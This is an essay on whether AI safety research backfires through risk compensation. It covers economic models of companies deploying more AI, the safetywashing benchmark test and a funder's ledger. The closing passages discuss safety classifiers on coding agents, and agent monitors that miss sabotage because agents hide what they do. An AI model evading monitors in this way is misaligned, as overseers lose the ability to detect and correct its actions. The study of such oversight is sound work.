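In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) found that a single major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. According to Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash but does not protect people beside the track.

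In Formula One, riskier driving seems to have offset more of the safety gain. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Riskier behavior probably offsets only part of the safety gain from most devices. It offsets the whole gain mainly among people with an unusually strong reason to go faster, such as racing drivers and perhaps taxi drivers. These studies mostly measure riskier driving per mile, not additional miles. With AI, the bigger response may be additional use.

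### A model in which safety work backfires

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of how safety work could make an AI catastrophe more likely. It has four quantities:

- *S* is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have done.
- *C* is the capability the company deploys, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely people use it.
- *P* is the probability of survival, meaning that the AI does not cause a catastrophe.
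- *k* is how much better the company considers a world without the new AI than a catastrophe, measured in the same units as *C*.

Survival becomes less likely as capability grows, and more likely as safety work grows:

*P* = exp(−*C* ÷ *S*)

Here exp(*x*) means e^*x*. The company gets *C* + *k* if all goes well and nothing if there is a catastrophe, so it chooses *C* to maximize *P* × (*C* + *k*). The solution takes three steps:

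1. A small increase in *C* raises the value of success by a proportion of 1 ÷ (*C* + *k*) for each unit added. It lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1 ÷ *S*.
2. The company keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. It therefore chooses *C* = *S* − *k*, or nothing at all if *S* is smaller than *k*.
3. Putting this choice into the formula for survival gives *P* = exp(−(1 − *k* ÷ *S*)).

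Suppose *k* is 1 and *S* is 2. The company deploys 1 unit of capability, and the chance of survival is 0.61. Safety researchers then double *S* to 4. If the company kept deploying 1 unit, the chance of survival would rise to 0.78, but it now deploys 3 units, so the chance falls to 0.47.

Total risk is again risk per unit × exposure. Each unit of capability carries a risk of 1 ÷ *S*, so doubling the safety work halves the risk per unit. But the amount of use triples, so total risk rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The company's choice is still rational, because the expected value of its gamble rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

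The result depends on *k*. If *k* is 0, the company considers having no AI as bad as a catastrophe. It then doubles its use whenever safety work doubles, so the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work is done. If *k* is positive, which seems far more likely, the company prefers having no AI to a catastrophe, so it holds back while the technology is very dangerous. Safety work removes its reason for holding back, and use grows faster than safety. If *k* is negative, the company considers having no AI worse than a catastrophe. It is already taking huge risks, and safety work raises the chance of survival.

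Trammell uses aviation to explain how safety improvements can backfire. If aircraft still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be very few crashes. Early safety improvements made mass air travel possible, and so increased the number of crashes.

The model's exact numbers are only illustrative, because they depend on the shape of the survival curve. With *P* = 1 − *C*² ÷ *S*, for instance, small amounts of capability are almost harmless. Doubling *S* from 2 to 4 still lowers survival when *k* is 1, but only from 0.85 to 0.81.

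### Why a limit on useful capability matters

The model so far assumes that the company can always gain by deploying more. In practice, more capability or wider use usually stops being worth having at some point, even if it is perfectly safe. Setting that limit at 3 units in the first version of the model changes the results greatly.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability deployed, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability deployed, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
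|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Once the company reaches the limit, further safety work only lowers its risk. The chance of survival therefore falls at first and then rises. Safety work, *S*, has to reach 6 before the chance of survival returns to 0.61, its value when *S* was 2.

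Airlines probably have little left to gain by taking more risk. A more reckless flight would offer passengers only a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved, and the fatal accident rate has fallen much faster than the number of flights has grown. Racing drivers have much more to gain, since going a little faster can win the race. Trammell thinks this helps to explain why riskier driving seems to offset more of the safety gain in NASCAR than on ordinary roads.

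He also compares heroin with alcohol. Far fewer people use heroin, presumably because it is so dangerous. If a chemist made it exactly as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people than either drug does now.

### Do AI companies hold back?

Safety work can backfire this way only if fear of an accident is holding a company back. A company that already deploys everything it can build has no restraint to give up, so safety work just makes its products safer. When Trammell published the model, a common objection was that AI companies were in roughly this position. He largely agreed, but expected restraint to matter more once AI became both more valuable and more dangerous. He did not claim to know how large the effect is for AI, but he suggested RLHF as a possible example, since more reliable models may make companies comfortable releasing more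 capable ones.

The objection is weaker in 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, then released Fable 5 once it had stronger safeguards, as a company below its limit does in the model. But the two decisions were only about two months apart. If fear of accidents delays releases by months rather than years, safety work can't bring them forward by much, and the offset should be modest.

Some safety research can instead lead companies to deploy less. Suppose a company believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has. With *S* at 4 and *k* at 1, it deploys 7 units instead of 3, and survival is 0.17. A test that reveals the true danger would lead the company to cut back to 3 units, which would raise survival to 0.47 without making the technology itself any safer. Research that measures danger therefore seems less likely to backfire than research that reduces it, at least if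 companies tend to be overconfident.

Trammell thinks an offset above 100% is a serious possibility but that most offsets are partial. Besides the limit on useful capability, he points out that companies take time to respond to a safety improvement, and until they do, everyone is safer. This delay can also mislead researchers, who may see no response to their work within a month and conclude that there won't be one.

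### What competition changes

The company in Trammell's model has no rivals. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues built the safety-performance tradeoff model, in which companies compete. Modeling Cooperation, a group that made an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and every company adopts it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

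In the model, a company can build a more capable system if it accepts more risk. A safety breakthrough lets it reach the same performance at lower risk, or higher performance at the same risk. A company with rivals is under pressure to choose higher performance, because otherwise it may lose to a rival that does.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a company can sell a cautious model with a 4% chance of disaster or a bold one with a 60% chance. A breakthrough then divides both risks by 15, to about 0.3% and 4%.

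Without a rival, the company would earn 100 from the cautious model and 102 from the bold one if no disaster happens. After the breakthrough, the cautious model would earn 99.7 on average and the bold one 97.9, so the company stays cautious and the risk of disaster falls to 0.3%.

Now suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100. The more capable model wins everything, and equal models split the prize. Before the breakthrough, two cautious companies can each expect 48. If one switched to the bold model, it would win the whole prize but keep it only 40% of the time, for an average of 40, so neither has a reason to switch first. After the breakthrough, a company can expect about 50 if both stay cautious and 96 if it alone switches, so both end up selling the bold model.

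| Situation | Risk before the breakthrough | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 4% | 0.3% |
| Two companies, both cautious at first | 4% | 4% |
| Two companies, both already selling the bold model | 60% | 4% |

In the second row, competition cancels the entire safety gain. In the third row, companies are at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where increasing performance further is too difficult or costly. They can't convert safety into performance, so the breakthrough makes everyone safer. A small safety improvement may therefore do the most good when companies are reckless, and the least when they are fairly careful and have room to become less so. If they are careful, only a large improvement is sure to help.

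Trager's collaborators think competition can wipe out a safety gain, but that the gain is highly unlikely in practice to increase total risk. In their model, total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions about how the improvement scales and how the race is decided. Trammell finds an increase more plausible, even without rivals. Neither model has been fitted to data on AI companies, so the disagreement is mostly about which assumptions are realistic. Trager's collaborators and Trammell both expect safety work to help in the end, because companies eventually run out of ways to turn it into performance.

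A safety technique can also move the performance boundary by making more capable systems easier to build, which lets companies at the boundary take more risks. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model leaves this out.

### The dangerous valley

A company may be willing to take a risk that the public would refuse, because it receives much of the profit and bears only a small part of the damage. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe how this can make a partial safety improvement harmful:

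- If an AI system is very unsafe, even a selfish company won't release it, because a disaster would hurt the company too.
- If the system is very safe, the company releases it and the public benefits.
- In between is a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the company to release but too dangerous for everyone else.

Trammell's model can show how wide the valley might be. Suppose *k* is 1 for the company but 3 for the public, because people outside the company are happier with the world as it is. Both value deployed capability equally, and the limit is again 3 units.

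| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the company deploys | Expected value to the company | Expected value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.89 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.75 | 4.12 |

The company gains from every increase in safety work. The public is worse off than it would be with no AI until *S* reaches about 4.3, and benefits after that. Researchers who raised *S* from 1 to 4 and stopped would have done harm, even though their work was necessary to reach 8.

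Guest and colleagues want governments to narrow the gap between the company's interests and the public's, but they do not conclude that safety research should stop. A regulator could require a licence to release risky systems, and companies could agree in advance to share extraordinary profits. Better security around model weights would also help, since it takes only one reckless owner to release a dangerous system.

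A licence seems the most direct remedy, because it would let safety work continue but block a system's release until it was out of the valley. But it works only if the regulator can tell where the valley ends. Regulators can also be too cautious, which is how some patients saw the FDA's approach to insulin pumps.

### How much more could a coding agent do?

For Claude Code's auto mode, there is enough data to calculate how much extra use would cancel the safety gain. In Anthropic's test, the paid testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (86.4%) and the classifier allowed 116 (11.0%). If nothing else changes, total harm rises only if the number of dangerous attempts grows by more than

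910 ÷ 116 = 7.8 times

That is a wide margin, but it rests on several assumptions, including that ordinary users check as poorly as the testers did and that the classifier does as well on real mistakes as on the obviously dangerous commands in the test. The classifier missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's own log, which lowers the margin to about 5.1. The table shows how much the margin depends on who is using the agent.

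| Earlier check on dangerous commands | Share let through | Break-even growth if the classifier misses 11% | Break-even growth if it misses 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.1 times | 5.9 times |
| People like the testers | 86.4% | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| A fairly attentive user | 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| A very careful reviewer | 5% | 0.45 times | 0.29 times |

Only the 86.4% comes from measurements of people. The 7.8 comes from the exact counts above. For the very careful reviewer, harm rises unless dangerous attempts fall by more than half, so there is no safety gain for more use to offset.

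The calculation also treats every dangerous command that gets through as equally harmful, but an agent working overnight might do more damage before anyone notices. If each command that got through did twice as much harm, the break-even point for people like the testers would drop from 7.8 to 3.9. Users who trust the classifier may also start giving the agent access to live systems that they used to keep away from it. That would be risk compensation in Peltzman's original sense, and it could raise the number of dangerous attempts without increasing the total number of actions.

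The ninefold increase in how long Claude works between interruptions doesn't measure dangerous attempts, even though it appears to exceed the break-even point. Suppose an agent asks for approval every 10 minutes during a task that takes 90 minutes of work. Without those prompts, it runs nine times as long between interruptions but executes exactly the same commands.

The 25% increase in code submissions is a closer measure of extra work. If dangerous attempts grew by the same amount, total harm would fall by about 84% (1.25 ÷ 7.8 = 0.16). Submissions are still a rough guide to exposure. A better measure would be the number of dangerous commands agents attempt per user each week, before and after the switch, including those the classifier blocks.

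## Judging safety research by what it adds to capability

In Trammell's model, safety work is a single quantity, but researchers and funders have to choose between projects. Some projects also make AI more capable, as RLHF did, while better security for an AI system's weights makes AI safer without making it more capable.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika used the term "capability externality" for a gain in AI capability that is a side effect of safety research. They argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that researchers should consider this effect when choosing what to work on.

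### Safety relative to capability

Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests and scores 70 on a general test. Method A raises refusals to 60% and leaves the test score unchanged. Method B raises refusals to 65% and the test score to 80. Hendrycks and Mazeika would favour method A, even though method B raises refusals more, because greater general ability can help or harm safety. A smarter model avoids more accidents but is also more useful to a criminal.

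They ask researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and general ability, and to improve what they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio. Their main example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

The ratio of safety to capability can't rank two projects that add some of each, because nobody knows how many points of general ability one point of safety is worth. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the most cautious researchers avoid adding general capability at all. That rule is easier to apply, but it would exclude most work on making AI follow instructions reliably.

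Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other people are already improving capability, and safety researchers can use the results.

### The safetywashing test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the idea into a test of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Hendrycks was one of the authors. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The test has three steps:

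1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 12, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Combine them into one capability score per model. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. For 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in scores.
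3. Rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, then calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Here *n* is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%. The correlation is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for reversed ones.

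In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62% |
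| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around refusals | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −86% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from one. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

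Whether a safety measure tracks capability can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ on a common measure called the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better, because the second is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

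Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models get bigger, because companies will probably deliver the safety properties that improve with size anyway. They also warned against relying on intuition to find those problems. The ETHICS benchmark supports the warning, because Hendrycks led its creation and its scores still tracked capability more closely than Chatbot Arena scores did.

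### What a correlation can't show

The test compares finished models, so it can't establish what made any of them safer. Large companies may build more capable models and also spend more on safety training. Their models would then score well on both capability and safety, even if the safety training added nothing to capability. To judge a particular technique, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues considered making this comparison a norm but thought developers would ignore it once a benchmark became popular.

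A low correlation isn't proof of quality either, as they acknowledge. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would pass easily.

Strong negative correlations are harder to interpret. WMDP passes because a company can't improve its score just by building a better model. But a model that knows nothing would score very well, so the score alone doesn't distinguish successful safety work from ignorance.

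### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest because they cover older models such as Llama 3. Later researchers used newer models and more realistic tests, and their results make a single "safety score" look less plausible.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity. The models' safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with their Chatbot Arena ratings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused benchmarks that had passed the safetywashing test and found that many barely correlated with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. Two benchmarks that pass the safetywashing test may therefore measure different things.

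*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more with capability rankings than with one another. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used measure of bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

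Desai and colleagues stress that their method doesn't explain such patterns. Safety may have many parts, in which case weak correlations between good benchmarks are normal.

The number of models also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Among seven models, those that resisted harmful tasks seemed worse at recognizing harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are a better sample than seven, but a difference between 35% and 45% in their results probably means little.

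Wang and colleagues also found that a program labelling every record "unsafe" would beat five of 21 models on the main score of the R-Judge benchmark. A funder who relied on that score could reward a tool that cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones.

### Protection before danger

Differential technology development applies a similar idea to whole technologies. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. *Differential technology development* (2022) also includes low-risk substitutes among the technologies to speed up, as governments do when they promote low-emission energy. The approach requires some ability to predict a technology's effects and to speed up or delay its arrival.

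The order of arrival is what counts:

change in unprotected time = months by which danger comes sooner − months by which protection comes sooner

Suppose a dangerous AI ability will appear in 2030 and a good defence in 2032. A research project brings the defence forward by 12 months but also brings the danger forward by 3. The unprotected period shrinks from 24 months to 15, so the project looks worthwhile. But it also leaves governments and other institutions three months less to prepare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that these institutions may not speed up when AI research does. It adds that AI may accelerate safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure.

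Those months are difficult to estimate, and people often disagree even about which technologies are protective. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country from attack but could also make it more willing to strike first. Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people concerned about AI would classify it that way now.

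Safety research is hardest to judge by what it adds to capability when one technique improves both safety and capability. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Researchers can't speed up one use without the other, but a company can control who gets the model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. That worked only because Anthropic could withhold the model from others for a while.

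*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because such technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some may be much easier to use than to stop. This is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but a partial defence can still save many lives.

### How safety research could do harm

One argument extends Cappelen and colleagues' point about the climber's chalk. If researchers stop a cleaning robot from occasionally killing babies, they make it profitable, and the profits fund more powerful successors. If those successors fail in similar ways, the earlier research still helps. If they behave well until they become capable of something much worse, the research may only have helped fund the disaster. The argument depends on whether dangerous failures develop gradually or appear suddenly, and evidence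 from today's models can't fully settle that.

Safety research can also create false confidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika accepted this as a future danger, but in 2022 they thought it more pressing that many companies had no credible safety effort. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that even research on forecasting AI abilities would enable dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits.

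A newer argument, from 2026, is about competition between companies. It has four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Safeguards cost computing power and time.
- Without regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

If all four are true, more safety research could put a reckless company in the lead. Suppose two companies start with equal capability. The reckless one doubles its capability every year, while safeguards slow the cautious one's progress by 10%. After three years, the reckless company's capability has grown 8-fold and the cautious company's about 6.5-fold. If safeguards slow progress by 20%, the cautious company's capability grows about 5.3-fold.

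The second premise is the weakest. Safeguards have drawbacks, but they also helped Anthropic release Fable 5 to the public. In 2026, the companies with the most elaborate safeguards were ahead of Moonshot, which can't enforce such protections, though one year is little evidence and those companies had other advantages. People usually conclude from this argument that regulation should make everyone adopt the safeguards, which is a reason to fund more policy work but not necessarily less research.

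### Why many researchers continue anyway

A common reply is that companies need some alignment to sell anything, so they would fix the cleaning robot without outside help. If so, safety researchers would do less harm, but also less good. In Nielsen's account, markets correct dangers well when customers suffer them immediately and visibly, as when aircraft makers learned from the crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed or falls on other people. Independent researchers therefore probably do most good on problems that customers wouldn't pay to solve.

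Defenders also say that others would soon have found the same methods. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether this was true of RLHF. If it is true, a project changes only when the methods arrive, so both its benefits and its harms should be counted only for the period before others would have found them.

A third reply is that there are too few safety researchers to speed up capability research much. Suppose ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety, and all are equally productive. If every safety researcher moved to capability, that research would speed up by only 10%. If a quarter of their present work accidentally advances capability, the effect is 2.5%, which would bring forward an advance due in ten years by about three months. This estimate helps correct exaggerated fears, but it assumes that safety researchers' ideas are of average importance to capability.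 A few ideas could matter far more if they removed an obstacle that had held everyone back, as critics of RLHF believe it did.

The best objection to this standard is that companies won't adopt a safety method that costs them too much. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that limiting a model's abilities can conflict with commercial aims, since the coding skill that customers want is also useful for cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to make safety features cheaper as well as avoid capability externalities. These aims are mostly compatible, because a cheaper monitor doesn't make the monitored model more capable. But if the cost of monitoring falls from 20% to 2% of the cost of running an agent, the same budget pays for about 18% more agent activity (1.20 ÷ 1.02), which can increase exposure to the agent's risks even though its capability hasn't changed.

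### A ledger for one project

A single ratio of safety to capability leaves out exposure and timing. A funder could instead fill in five entries for each project. In the invented example below, a university team wants to build a monitoring tool for AI agents that maintain companies' computer systems. The tool pauses an agent when it detects sabotage or a serious mistake. Customers now run these agents for 1 million hours a year, with 20 serious incidents.

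| Entry | Monitoring tool (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| Direct risk reduction | Stops 60% of serious incidents, leaving 8 per million hours |
| Capability added | None measured: agents finish 70% of test tasks without the tool and 69% with it |
| Deployment made possible | Companies add 800,000 hours of unattended work a year |
| Who would have done it anyway, and when | A security firm, 12 months later |
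| Limit on use | Unattended agents stay off live customer systems for the first year |

Without the limit, incidents fall from 20 a year to 14.4 (8 × 1.8) if the new hours are no riskier than the old ones. But unattended agents on live systems might be twice as risky. In that case, the old hours would produce 8 incidents and the new ones 12.8, for a total of 20.8, slightly more than before the tool existed.

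If the limit halves the extra work to 400,000 hours and keeps the risk of that work at the ordinary level, the total falls by 8.8 incidents to 11.2. The security firm would have built a similar tool a year later, so the team should claim credit for only about one year of that benefit, unless its limit becomes the industry's normal practice. The team should also say who will enforce the limit, since a condition in a software licence is easy to ignore.

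The capability entry could change after the project ends, because companies might use the monitor's records of mistakes to train more capable agents. The team could restrict that use, but that would also prevent companies from training agents to make fewer dangerous mistakes.

The 60% is the most important number to check. OpenAI's monitor caught GPT-6 Astra roughly 11% of the time. If the university's tool stopped only that share of incidents because agents hid what they were doing, there would be about 25 incidents a year even with the limit. The tool has to stop at least 29% to break even at 1.4 million hours. The team should test it against agents that try to evade it before any company uses it to justify less supervision.
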